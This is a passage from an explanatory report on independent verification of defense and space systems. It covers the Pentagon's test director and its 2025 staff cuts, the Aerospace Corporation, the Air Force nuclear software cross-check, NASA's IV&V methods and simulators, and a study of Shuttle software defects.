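An independent checker can be a public office created by law, a permanent nonprofit organization, or a separate team appointed for each project under strict rules. US defense programs use all three. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the "test director" from here on) oversees weapons testing for the Pentagon. The Aerospace Corporation assesses military satellites and the rockets that launch them. Under the Air Force's Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, a team separate from the developer examines software that could help arm or launch a nuclear weapon.

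### The Pentagon's test director

Congress created the test director's office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in the Vietnam War and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed tests. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the Senate vote was 91 to 5.

The office deals with operational testing, a form of validation in which typical military users try out a weapon in the field, under realistic combat conditions, to find out whether it is effective and suitable.

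Most of the office's powers come from section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code, which PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces with its amendments. The president appoints the Director from civilian life with the Senate's consent, and must base the choice on fitness for the job, without regard to party. The president can remove the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons.

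The Director and the office's staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons. The Director can take a concern straight to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. Congress added that right in 1994, the year after it deleted a sentence under which the Director reported to the Secretary personally.

The Director has access to any Defense Department record that the Director considers necessary, including the data behind computer simulations used in operational testing, and can send observers to any operational test. The military services run most of the tests and must report the results. The office is therefore more like the second team that NASA appoints to monitor a checker hired by the developer than like the engineers in Fairmont.

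The Director must report to the Secretary and Congress at the same time, by January 31 each year. The report must cover any waivers of testing requirements during the year, any concerns the waivers raised, and what the department is doing about those concerns. NASA's inspector general found this kind of record missing for the TDRS-K satellite.

The office has its own line in the president's budget, but each weapon program pays for its own operational tests, according to PolicyRisk's summary of section 4171, the law that governs those tests. A program manager who is short of money therefore has a reason to want fewer tests. The law limits the manager's influence by letting the Director decide how many units of a major weapon the department must buy for testing. Contractor employees who worked on a weapon can't run its operational tests, and an analysis based only on simulations doesn't count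 as an operational test.

The test director can delay a major program but can't cancel it. Under the original statute, operational testing couldn't begin until the Director approved the plan in writing, and full production had to wait for the Director's report. In 1989 Congress moved both rules to what is now section 4171. The Pentagon may decide to use a weapon, or to spend procurement money on it, before the full-production decision, but the Director must then report "as soon as practicable," according to OpenJurist's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*.

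The Pentagon can also buy a weapon after the report shows that it performs badly, but the congressional defense committees receive the same report and can refuse to fund the purchase.

### The Aerospace Corporation

The Aerospace Corporation has advised military space programs since 1960. It runs a federally funded research and development center for the Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites, according to the International Astronautical Federation's *The Aerospace Corporation*. Such centers are private organizations that the government funds for years at a time to do work it can't easily do itself or buy from industry. Federal procurement rules give them wider access to government and supplier data than ordinary contractors get, and require them to be free of conflicts of interest.

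The corporation has more than 4,500 employees and took in $1.29 billion in fiscal 2023. A permanent center of that size can keep engineers who have studied many rockets, so the National Research Council's concern that outsiders know too little about the system applies less to it.

The Aerospace Corporation's work on SpaceX's Falcon 9 shows how long independent verification can take. In December 2018, the rocket, the Air Force's first newly certified one in 20 years, carried the first GPS III navigation satellite. *Mission Success of Falcon 9 GPS III SVO1 Launch* (2018), published by the corporation, reports that it worked with SpaceX for six years and performed a complete independent verification of both the rocket and the satellite.

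Different companies built the rocket and the satellite, so it helps to have one checker study both designs. That checker is more likely to notice an integration defect, such as a rocket vibration that would crack a bracket on the satellite, than one that studies only the rocket.

Aerospace advises the government officials who decide whether to launch. The duties listed in Zero G Talent's *Launch Operations and Integration Engineer*, a job advertisement for a post at Cape Canaveral, include giving technical evaluations to the government's director of engineering and director of operations. An official could overrule Aerospace but would have to explain that decision if the rocket failed.

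The Aerospace Corporation doesn't depend on SpaceX for this work, but it depends on the government offices that buy the launches and want their satellites in orbit. This resembles the "modified" form of independence, in which one office directs and pays both the developer and the checker. Aerospace's size and long relationship with the government probably make it harder to intimidate than a small contractor, but they also give it a strong reason to keep its main customer satisfied.

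The Aerospace Corporation also works for commercial customers. Its *Launch and Reentry Safety* explains that commercial launch companies have disrupted the older practice of comprehensive safety reviews, and it offers a more flexible version of Aerospace's flight readiness process, adapted to each launch operator's needs and limitations. When the customer is the launch operator, however, the operator is paying for the review of its own rocket, so Aerospace gives up some of the financial independence it has in its government work.

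### The Air Force's nuclear cross-check

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, revised 2022) sets out the rules for the nuclear cross-check. They apply to software that handles the data used to target, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe.

A cross-check team must show that the software does what it should and does nothing else that could endanger nuclear safety. For example, a missile must not launch without the proper authorization codes. Entering the correct codes in a test shows that they work, but not that they are necessary. Engineers conventionally call such negative requirements untestable, according to Inknowvation's summary of a research proposal by Analytic Design Laboratories. With an eight-digit code, a tester would have to try 99,999,999 wrong codes, and would still miss a path through the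 software that skipped the code check.

The Air Force requires the independent team to examine the source code and to consider that someone may have planted a fault on purpose. For less sensitive software, the Air Force Safety Center can require a less strict check called a Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation. The team doing this check is also independent, but it may use the developer's test procedures and doesn't have to search for sabotage.

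A full cross-check proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The program office, which manages the weapon's development, chooses a team, and the Safety Center's nuclear weapons branch approves the choice.
2. The team turns the safety rules into detailed requirements of its own and writes a plan for verifying them, which the Safety Center must also approve.
3. It gets its programming tools from their original suppliers, not from the developer, and examines the code.
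4. It should then compile the code itself and compare the result, bit for bit, with the software that the developer delivered. A difference could mean that the weapon would run a program the team hadn't checked.
5. It sends its report directly to the Safety Center, not through the developer.

The Air Force separates the verification team from the developer more strictly than NASA does. The two can't belong to the same company or government organization. If both are government organizations, they may share a manager only at the level of a major command's commander or an agency's director. The developer can't employ a former team member on the same program for three years or the length of the latest software release cycle, whichever is longer, though that person may work elsewhere in the developer's company.

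Members of the verification team sign nondisclosure agreements and may not share the team's methods, plans or other verification data with the developer. This secrecy makes it harder for a developer to write software that merely passes the tests, and for a saboteur to learn what the team will check. But it also prevents the routine conversations that the National Research Council's committee considered the most valuable part of checking the Shuttle's software. A developer who has misunderstood a safety rule may not find out until the problem has gone through the Safety Center and the program office.

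The rules for interfaces depend on whether the Air Force has already certified the software. A team checking new software should ask to see the components that exchange data with it only if the team recognizes a possible safety problem. When a developer changes certified software that needs a full cross-check, the team must analyze every component that connects to that software. If these rules applied to the engine valve in the invented spacecraft, a change to the flight computer's message timing would require the team to analyze the valve controller.

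The developer can do the retesting for changes that the Safety Center thinks are unlikely to affect nuclear functions. The Air Force recommends that these tests concentrate on interfaces, because a test of the whole system may be too coarse to expose an error between two components, especially one that occurs only in rare conditions.

The rules also exempt some commercial software. A program office can use certain products in the facilities that support nuclear weapons without independent verification if, for example, they have been on the market for at least five years, but it should explain why each product is suitable. Years of use elsewhere are some evidence that a product works, but they don't show that it will work with the equipment around it.

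The cross-check team's report helps the Safety Center decide whether the software meets the requirements for nuclear safety certification, but the team has no power to halt a weapon's development. A program office that can't meet a requirement should seek a deviation, the Air Force's equivalent of a waiver.

### How the arrangements compare

| | Test director | The Aerospace Corporation | Nuclear cross-check team |
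|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The president, with the Senate's consent | The government hires the corporation, which chooses its own staff | The program office, with the Safety Center's approval |
| Who pays | The Pentagon budget funds the office; each weapon program funds its own tests | Mainly the government, under contract | The program office arranges the work; the developer must not control the money |
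| What it may see | Any Defense Department record the Director considers necessary | Government and supplier data needed for its work | Source code and other data needed to establish compliance |
| To whom it reports | The Secretary of Defense and Congress | Government launch officials | The Air Force Safety Center |
| Can it stop a program? | It can hold up a major program's tests or full-production decision, but not cancel it | No; officials decide whether to launch | No; the Safety Center decides on certification |

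A statutory office suits a checker that may have to criticize senior officials, because those officials can't take away its legal powers on their own. A permanent center suits work that takes years to learn. The cross-check suits software in which even a deliberate fault must be caught, but it probably costs too much for ordinary software. These arrangements can be combined, as the Pentagon did when the test director's office relied on the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, for technical help.

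In all of these arrangements, the checker depends on someone else to act on a finding. The cross-check connects findings to action most directly, because its report goes to an organization that also rules on certification. The test director's warnings reach more people, including members of Congress, but nobody has to follow them.

Their findings are harder to compare. The test director's annual reports are the natural source for faults in particular weapons, but the Pentagon removed them from the public website in 2026. Cross-check reports go to the Safety Center, and the Air Force manual contains rules, not past findings. Aerospace's 2018 announcement describes a successful launch but doesn't name any integration defect that its engineers caught. The launch's success doesn't show what their work contributed, because the rocket might have flown just as well without it.

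### The 2025 cut to the test director's staff

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best weapons quickly. He also ended the office's contractor support and predicted savings of $300 million a year.

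Estimates of the cut depend on the starting count. Military Times reported 94 staff before the order, which would make the cut about half. CBS News reported 118 civilian staff alone, and the Government Accountability Office counted 126 authorized civilian positions, some of which were probably vacant. Warren's office put the reduction at about 74% of staff and almost 80% of the budget.

The 80% figure is consistent with CBS's report that the office cost about $377 million a year, but staff cuts alone can't explain such a large saving. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) put the number of affected contract staff at 100 to 200. Even if the order removed 200 of them and 96 civilian positions, the Pentagon would have to save about $1 million per person to reach $300 million. Much of the saving would have to come from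 other spending, such as the test programs the office supported.

In June 2025, Senator Warren warned that the cut could break the law and would cost service members' lives (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Section 139 requires the Director to have enough staff to carry out the office's legal duties. Hegseth's order targeted work outside those duties, so the legal dispute depends partly on whether 30 civilians could do the required work.

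GAO studied the effects from January to June 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes some improvements, including simpler processes and a new group for space and strategic warfare. But the staff who assess individual weapons told GAO they had more programs to cover, programs outside their expertise, or both. They pointed to a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

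When work on the Institute for Defense Analyses' contract stopped, the office's staff also lost access for about two months to the Pentagon's raw test data, which the institute managed. The Director still had a legal right to the records, but the office had no central copy. A checker that stores its evidence with a contractor needs a way to reach it after the contract ends.

The office oversaw 173 programs in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024. The number had stayed between 237 and 266 since 2021. Programs fell by about 35%, much less than authorized civilian positions, so the number of programs per position rose from about two to nearly six. Staffing recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, which would bring the ratio down to about four.

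Not every program left the list because of the staff cut. GAO's sources also cited completed testing, cancellations, mergers and decisions that oversight was no longer necessary. Those decisions might reflect either a program's low risk or the shortage of staff. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, gives a slightly larger figure of 99 programs, including the Army's new rifle.

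The order also eliminated the office's senior civilian deputy directors. GAO found that their positions had put the office on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programs. A mid-level employee may have the same legal access to a general's program as a senior official, but is probably easier for the general to ignore.

Much of GAO's evidence came from the office's own staff, who had reason to defend it but also knew the workload best. They warned that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not identify a fielded weapon with a serious fault that the office would have caught before the cuts. Such a case might take years to appear, and with fewer people testing, some faults may be discovered only in combat.

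### What Congress did

Congress responded in the defense authorization act of December 18, 2025, which required the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the Director to do the job. The act also authorized the Director to use federally funded research centers for work such as planning tests and analyzing data, and told the Secretary to fund that work. It did not set a minimum number of staff or reverse Hegseth's order.

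The act also protects seven testing activities until September 30, 2027, according to Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. They include programs that assess cybersecurity and study how well aircraft survive attack. The Secretary can't close them, merge them or reduce their effectiveness without a waiver, which requires sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days. The savings Hegseth expected may have included money spent on these activities.

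Another provision, however, now requires the Director to make sure that operational testing supports the objectives of the defense acquisition system, the Pentagon's process for developing and buying weapons. Since Hegseth has made speed the system's main principle, a future Secretary could use this wording to argue that a long test goes against the Director's duty. But the Director is still legally independent of the acquisition officials and could reply that buying weapons that work is also one of the system's objectives.

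Several questions were still open in early October 2026. GAO reported in June that the office was analyzing its workforce and workload, and suggested that Congress consider whether the Director has enough authority over staffing. GAO also asked whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programs and those in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast track. As of February, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work.

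The Pentagon may also want a smaller budget for the office. Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, which relays an article from the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, reports a proposal to cut the budget by two thirds for 2027. If that secondhand figure is right, the Pentagon would have to explain how the remaining money satisfies the December law.

Any new legislation will have to wait until after the midterm elections. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, in War on the Rocks, reports that the House passed its defense bill for fiscal 2027 in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest over the war with Iran. Congress then adjourned at the end of September. Even a new law might not settle the matter, because the administration has disputed some of the limits in the 2025 act. Congress's main remedy is to withhold money, which would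 be a poor fix if the problem is that the test director has too little.

### The missing reports

By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed all of the test director's unclassified annual reports from the office's public website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. A department official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into detailed profiles of US military weaknesses.

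That concern is reasonable, since harmless facts can reveal a sensitive one when combined. But the reports had been public for years, and other governments have probably kept copies. The Pentagon also removed them when critics were asking whether its faster purchasing would give soldiers untested weapons, a question the reports would help answer.

Congress had already limited the Pentagon's ability to hide new reports. In 2022 it required the Director to give Congress a version with no restrictions on sharing, even if the full report is only "controlled unclassified" (sensitive but not classified). Section 139 doesn't require the Pentagon to post that version online, but Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued in August 2026 that Congress had always intended the public to have it. They asked Hegseth to restore the reports.

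The test director can still report to Congress, but outsiders can no longer easily use the official website to see which problems the office found or whether the services fixed them. This gap is worth closing at the start when designing a new checker. A rule requiring publication, with a defined process for removing sensitive details, would be harder to get around.

### Do independent testers delay weapons?

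Hegseth defends the cut by arguing that testing takes time soldiers may not have. In November 2025, he said that the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." It would accept a greater chance of buying a flawed weapon to reduce the danger to troops who would otherwise fight with an older one. This is a serious argument when the enemy is changing its methods quickly and the current weapon is poor, because a fairly good jammer this year may save more lives than an excellent one in three years.

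An outside tester can delay a program by asking for more test units, more realistic conditions or another round of trials. Because the program manager answers for the schedule and the tester is blamed mainly for missed faults, the tester may ask for more testing than a weapon needs. An office that can hold up full production should therefore have to explain what it expects each additional test to reveal.

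Testing often reveals delays that began earlier in a program. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and argued in its subtitle that requiring mature technologies could allow faster delivery. A December 2025 GAO review found that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely failed to reflect leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. If testers are brought in only after the design is finished, any fault they find will be expensive to fix, and the repair will look like a delay caused by the test.

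The Pentagon can also put a weapon into use before the test director reports. The test director's office had only 15 of about 110 fast-track efforts on its list, so most of them weren't waiting for its approval. This weakens the claim that the office was a major cause of slow delivery, at least on the fast track, though it may have delayed some of the large programs it watched closely.

Neither side has published a good measure of how much operational testing delays programs. GAO's reviews identify other causes of delay but don't show how many months testing adds, and Warren and Norcross were still asking in August 2026 for the analysis behind Hegseth's savings estimate. A useful test would compare the time to delivery and the cost of later repairs for programs that left the oversight list and similar ones that stayed. It would need to account for the possibility that the office dropped the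 easiest programs, which would have moved faster anyway.

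## Checking the parts and their interfaces, step by step

NASA's independent checkers spend most of their time reading, and they start long before there is any software to run. The staff in Fairmont follow a technical framework, *IVV 09-1* (2023), which covers a mission from the first plan to its operation in space. A mistake in a requirement can cost 100 times as much to fix once the system is operating, according to research cited in *The Role of Independent V&V In Upstream Software Development Processes* (1996), which Steve Easterbrook wrote while he was a researcher at the Fairmont facility.

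At every step, the checkers ask Greg Blaney's three questions, which cover what the software should do, what it should not do, and how it responds to adverse conditions. For the hypothetical spacecraft's engine valve, they would check that it opens on command and stays open during a burn, that it never opens while the spacecraft is docked, and that restarting the flight computer does not close it.

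### The seven steps

| Step | What the checker reads or runs | What it asks | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | Project schedules, risk assessments, results from similar missions | Which software deserves attention, and when will the material be ready? | A plan, revised as the project changes |
| 2. Concept | Mission goals, feasibility studies, proposed architecture | Does the chosen solution rest on a false assumption? | Issues about missing parts, hazards and security threats |
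| 3. Requirements | System, software and interface requirements | Are they clear, consistent and testable, and would they meet users' needs? | Issues about single requirements and conflicts between them |
| 4. Test documents | Test plans, cases and procedures, and the simulators they rely on | Would these tests show that the software works, even when something goes wrong? | Issues about untested requirements and unrealistic simulators |
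| 5. Design | Architecture, detailed designs, interface designs | Does the design include everything required and nothing more? | Issues about gaps, additions and weak handling of faults |
| 6. Code | Source code, the developer's test results, sometimes the checker's own tests | Does the code match the design, and did the tests come out as expected? | Issues in the code and unexplained test results |
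| 7. Operations | Procedures, training material, fault reports, software updates | Can operators use the system correctly, and does any change create a new danger? | Issues about procedures and updates |

Before a major project review, the checkers also report the most serious issues, say whether the documents meet the review's criteria, and recommend next steps. They give issues of severity 1 or 2 an extra internal peer review before sending them to the project.

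The plan has to settle practical matters, such as which of the developer's document stores the checkers can open and how they will access proprietary information. If the valve's builder refuses to share its source code, the checkers need to know before the code is due, while NASA can still negotiate.

At the concept stage, the checkers ask whether reused software suits its new job. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost in 1996 with a payload worth $500 million. Easterbrook attributed the loss mainly to a failure to apply the new requirements to every part of a design that dated from Ariane 4. A number overflowed in a non-critical function, and in response the fault protection software shut down two healthy computers.

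The checkers read requirements as a set, because two sensible requirements can contradict each other. In *Experiences Using Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling*, Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues describe a contradiction in the requirements for software meant to protect the Saturn probe Cassini from its own faults. Under the high-level requirements, any fault detected during the response to an earlier one was treated as a symptom of the earlier fault. Under the lower-level requirements, the spacecraft had to drop its response if a more urgent fault appeared. The team judged the lower-level version correct, but a programmer who followed the high-level requirements would have built something different.

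The test-document step comes before design in the framework because developers can plan tests as soon as they have requirements. In 2021 NASA added an objective to this step after its checkers, who had concentrated on tests, missed requirements that the developers meant to verify by analysis, demonstration or inspection.

The steps can overlap, and the checkers may have to return to an earlier step because of a later finding. If the valve's builder changes the timeout while writing the code, the checkers must reread the interface requirements and the planned tests.

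### Following a message between two suppliers

NASA has its checkers examine interfaces in the requirements, the design and the code. On the invented spacecraft, they would start by comparing the two companies' requirements for units, identification codes, the interval between messages, and what each side does when a message is missing. If they are allowed to read both companies' documents, they can find the original mismatch before anyone has written code.

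Once the companies have agreed on the longer timeout of 250 milliseconds, the checkers trace a "keep open" message from the code that creates it, across the data link, to the code that resets the controller's timer. They learn that the link, which a third company built, can hold a message for up to 120 milliseconds when traffic is heavy. The flight computer sends a message every 150 milliseconds. If one message arrives immediately and the next is held for 120 milliseconds, they arrive 270 milliseconds apart, so the valve closes. Comparing the first two companies' requirements would not have exposed this, because neither document mentions the delay.

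Finally, they run both companies' software together in a simulator and restart the flight computer during a burn. A careful reader could have predicted that the valve would close, but the test also shows what happens next, such as whether the valve reopens cleanly when the messages resume.

Whitman and Starn (2024), in *Adaptive Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Reduces Risk of Software Impacting Safety*, describe the checking of the Artemis Moon missions. They argue that tests often show more convincingly than other methods that data and commands flow correctly, especially across interfaces.

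### A worked example from the Space Station

In the mid-1990s, Easterbrook and his colleagues helped Intermetrics, the International Space Station's independent checker, examine requirements while the developers were still writing them. Boeing's Houston division supervised the software, three other contractor groups wrote key parts, and Russia, Japan, Canada and the European Space Agency were to supply more. The station would have over 45 flight computers and about 1.1 million lines of flight code (Easterbrook and Callahan, 1997, *Formal Methods for V&V of partial specifications*). The construction schedule prevented the builders from testing the whole system together before assembling it in orbit, so errors in the documents could easily have reached space.

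The researchers studied the main data bus, a shared link that carries messages between the station's computers and devices. One computer, the bus controller, controls the messages. If it detects errors in two consecutive processing frames (rounds of its repeating work), it must choose among six remedies: changing to the other bus, resetting the communication channel, resetting a circuit card, or switching to a backup for one device, for the controller itself or for every device.

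The developers' rules for choosing a remedy were written in English. The rule for switching every device to its backup was a single sentence of more than 100 words. It listed conditions with an "or" before the last one, and it wasn't clear whether the "or" applied only to the last two conditions or to the whole list. If it applied to the whole list, a recent reset of the circuit card could have allowed this drastic remedy before the controller had tried its own backup.

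Easterbrook and Callahan gave the sentence to four people who knew how to write such rules as tables, two of them experts on the subject. Each wrote a different table. The researchers then compared the tables, discussed each disagreement, and settled on a version that differed from all four. The excerpt below omits seven conditions that must be true in every case. The controller should switch all the devices if any one column matches the situation.

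| Condition | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting the card is disabled | Yes | Yes | Either | Either |
| The controller reset the card in the last 10 major frames | Either | Either | Yes | Yes |
| The controller reset the channel within the last major frame | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Resetting the channel is disabled | Either | Yes | Either | Yes |

A major frame lasts 10 seconds. In every column, the controller has either tried the milder remedies recently or is not allowed to use them. This pattern is hard to see in the English sentence.

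The team made a table for each of the six remedies and combined them into a model in SCR, a notation for writing requirements as tables. A software tool then checked whether every combination of failures led to some remedy and whether any combination led to two different ones. The model failed the second check because every pair of rows overlapped. The developers had intended the controller to try the remedies in a fixed order, but the written conditions did not fully enforce that order. The tool also exposed a missing requirement that the controller check whether changing buses was disabled before doing it.

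Next, the researchers spent two days translating the model for SPIN, a program that explores the sequences of events a model allows. This revealed a timing error. Some rules depended on whether the controller had tried a remedy "in the previous processing frame". But the controller paused after each remedy, then waited for errors in two frames in a row before acting again, so at least one frame always separated a remedy from the next action. The controller could therefore never use a rule that required a remedy in the previous frame.

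The study covered 15 pages and took one person, working part time, about 1.5 months of effort over four months. Some results came too late to help. New drafts appeared about every two months, and one fixed the overlaps before the team had finished its analysis. The checkers had already reported informally that the order needed stating, and Easterbrook and Callahan concluded that the overlap check had added no further value. The timing error is better evidence for the method. Easterbrook and colleagues thought the problems found by checking the model's properties would probably have been missed at that stage without that check.

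The team had shown that the rules were inconsistent but had not validated them by checking whether they would rescue a failing bus. It had planned to compare the rules with an analysis of how the bus might fail, but stopped when it learned that the developers were substantially rewriting that section. The team built a separate model because it had trouble getting the developers' own models of the failures and wanted to avoid inheriting their assumptions.

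A separate model can contain its own errors. The researchers first took "the major frame" and "the last major frame" to mean the same thing, when one meant the current frame and the other the previous one. Misreadings like this could lead checkers to report a nonexistent fault or miss a real one. The researchers therefore wrote down every assumption to ask the developers about.

Easterbrook added another safeguard. The checkers never gave the developers their models to use in place of the original specification, because they would later have been checking their own work. They could still recommend using tables, and the developers at first refused because of the schedule but later used them for some of their revisions.

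### Testing in a separate simulator

Once there is software to run, the Fairmont program can test it in simulated spacecraft. NASA's *Jon McBride Software Testing and Research* is a short introduction to the team that builds them. Morris (2017), in *Independent Testing*, writing as the team's leader, compared four kinds of test setup:

| Setup | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full software simulation running the flight software unchanged | Realistic, with the widest choice of tests | Takes moderate effort and depends on the developer's software releases |
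| Real hardware combined with simulation, running the flight software unchanged | Most realistic | Costs most, is hardest to build and offers few ways to introduce faults |
| Flight software recompiled for a different computer | May take less effort, and the developer may already have one | Does not run exactly what will fly |
| One subsystem, recompiled | Gives a quick check of an algorithm or a small unit | Does not run exactly what will fly, and separating the subsystem can take a lot of work |

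A full software simulation is better for finding integration defects than testing a single subsystem, where the other side of the interface is missing. In the simulation, checkers can run unmodified software from several suppliers and introduce faults that would be difficult or dangerous to create in real equipment.

Before relying on a simulator, the checkers run some of the developer's tests on it and compare the results. Morris shows readings from a spacecraft's attitude control system over about 50 minutes, taken from the developer's tests and from the Fairmont simulator. A close match does not rule out a mistake common to both setups, such as a wrong assumption about how a motor behaves.

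The simulators are also not fully independent of the developers. According to NASA's *IV&V JSTAR Projects*, an undated page written before the first Artemis flight, the simulator for the Space Launch System rocket combined NASA's Marshall center's models of the sensors, moving parts and communications with the Fairmont team's models of the flight computers. For the Orion capsule, the team used a simulator developed by Lockheed Martin, Orion's builder. This saved work, but an error in a shared simulator could mislead both the developers and the team checking their work.

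NASA credits the rocket simulator with exposing defects in the code that connects the flight software to the computer hardware, and claims that the other checks would have missed them. NASA published no comparison to support that claim, but this code deals directly with the flight computers, the part of the rocket that the checkers had modeled themselves.

The independent verification team for Artemis now uses a platform called ARRISTOTLE that connects simulations of Orion, the rocket and the ground systems through simulated cables. The team runs actual flight and ground software on it and concentrates on dangerous events that involve more than one system, such as launch aborts and lost communications. Whitman and Starn describe plans to add the Gateway station, the Human Landing System and mission control where possible.

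NASA engineers who had used simulators to investigate spacecraft problems concluded that some cases would always require hardware equivalent to what flies.

### How much is reading and how much is testing

The framework sets no ratio between the two. Its steps from concept to operations contain 53 numbered objectives, and none explicitly requires the checkers to run their own tests. To confirm that the code works reliably, for example, they can read it, examine the developer's test results or run it themselves. Morris describes independent testing as a supplement to the other kinds of analysis. In practice, the checkers review the developer's evidence throughout the project and add their own tests where they see the greatest risk.

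This makes them dependent on the developer. NASA's *SWE-141*, the handbook page on which projects need a checker, requires the project to supply the information the checkers need. If a developer sends documents late or leaves something out, the review suffers. An accurate test report can also mislead, as the valve builder's would have.

Faults that depend on exact timing are hard to find by reading. Morris lists several that are more practical to find by running the software, including two programs that each wait forever for the other, several failures at once, and problems that appear only after long operation. On one mission, the checkers flagged stored sequences of commands as a risk. The project responded with stricter design and peer reviews but left more testing as only a possibility. The checkers therefore ran their own tests and had found 15 issues by March 2017.

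Testing also has drawbacks. The checkers have to wait for working software, and they learn only about the situations they try. If they had not thought to restart the flight computer during a burn, the valve would have passed. And if they test against a wrong requirement, software that does the wrong thing will pass.

The Artemis checkers use a scoring system to combine the different kinds of evidence. Whitman and Starn base it on Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of calculating how far evidence supports a claim while leaving room for uncertainty. In simplified form, the formula is:

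belief = (c₁ × r₁ + c₂ × r₂ + …) × (1 − d)

Each c is the most that one kind of check can add to confidence in the claim. Each r is the rigor of the method used, and d is the doubt caused by unresolved issues. d grows with the number and severity of those issues.

This example uses invented numbers to score the claim that a valve stays open throughout a burn. Checking the requirements can add up to 0.3, checking the code up to 0.3, and testing up to 0.4. Each maximum is multiplied by the rigor of the check, which is 0.5 for the requirements and 0.6 for the code. If the checkers only read the developer's test results, with a rigor of 0.4, the total is 0.15 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.49. If they run their own simulation, with a rigor of 0.9, the total rises to 0.69. An unresolved issue with a doubt of 0.2 lowers that to about 0.55.

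The score lets the checkers compare plans consistently, but it does not mean that the valve has a 55% chance of working, because people chose the inputs. The checkers set a target for each claim, subtract the confidence they think the developer's work already deserves, and plan enough checking to make up the difference. They revise these plans every three months.

### The 2026 review of software hazards

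In April 2026, NASA reported that it had used generative AI to extract every hazard with a software element from its Cross-Program Hazard Tool, a shared record of dangers identified by different programs. The review found the same kinds of hazard recurring in Orion, the Space Launch System, the Gateway station, a rocket called Ares I and related systems. NASA listed ten. One was a general category of defects in requirements, design or code, which can cause any of the others. NASA did not sort the list by whether a hazard crosses boundaries, but the remaining nine can all spread from one part of a spacecraft to another:

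| Recurring hazard | How it can spread |
|---|---|
| The flight computer sends wrong commands, timing signals or data | Critical systems act on them |
| The navigation unit produces invalid data | Guidance software steers from a false position or attitude |
| Software misreads how fast the vehicle is rotating | Attitude control makes the wrong correction |
| Commands from the flight computer go missing or arrive corrupted | Other systems do not act when they should |
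| Software loses or corrupts guidance data while handling or routing it | Control software works from a false picture of the vehicle |
| Commands go out at the wrong time, by the wrong route or to the wrong device | The wrong equipment responds, or the right equipment responds at the wrong moment |
| The separation between programs on one computer fails | A fault in one program disturbs another |
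| A configuration file contains wrong values | Correct software behaves incorrectly |
| Redundant units share the same software defect | The backup fails along with the main unit |

The valve's timing mismatch would fit several of these rows, which supports NASA's advice to focus independent checking on timing and command routing. NASA also recommends deliberately introducing faults, disturbing the timing of events, independently auditing configuration files, and considering different software for backup units in the most critical functions. For commercial software, it suggests auditing the suppliers' processes.

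The article does not name the AI model, give the number of hazards in each category, or report how often the model's classifications agreed with those of engineers. Readers therefore have little basis for judging the method and cannot tell how much the order of the list reflects frequency, severity or the wording of the hazard reports. The article also appears to be wrong in equating "I-loads" with moments of inertia. On the Shuttle, the term meant initialization loads, the mission-specific values that engineers loaded into the flight software. NASA does not say whether the AI model or a person supplied the article's explanation.

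Recurrence is weaker evidence if one program reused another's equipment or copied its hazard reports, because the same hazard in both programs might reflect a single original judgment. The review could also cover only hazards that engineers had already recorded. If nobody had noticed a timing mismatch between the valve controller and the flight computer, the AI model would have had no record of it to extract.

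## What NASA's checkers found, and how the findings were closed

The most detailed public count of an independent checker's findings comes from the Space Shuttle. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, analyzed the 777 issues that the Shuttle's outside checkers logged from 1988, when they started work, to mid-1999. An issue is a possible problem that may not prove to be a defect.

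Marvin Zelkowitz and Ioana Rus, of the University of Maryland and the Fraunhofer Center in Maryland, a software research institute, had records from both the checkers and the company that developed the software. They were outsiders to the Shuttle program, but the Fairmont facility helped pay for the study through a subcontract. The facility had an interest in a favorable result because it had managed the Shuttle's independent checking since 1997. Readers can redo much of the arithmetic from the study's tables.

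### The software and its releases

The Shuttle carried five flight computers. Four ran the primary software, and the fifth ran the backup, which covered the most critical phases of a flight. Running the same software on four computers protects the crew if one breaks, but a programming mistake would probably affect all four. The study covered both sets of software but left out the engine controllers.

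NASA issued a new release of the software about once a year. Developing one could take up to 28 months, so about three were usually in progress at once. Each release changed an average of about 45,000 lines of code, and the shared core had about 450,000.

The developer wrote and tested the changes, then delivered the software to NASA. Zelkowitz and Rus call the delivery date the "release date," although NASA and others could keep testing for another year before the software flew. The checkers could therefore find a defect after release but still before flight.

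### How the checkers ranked an issue

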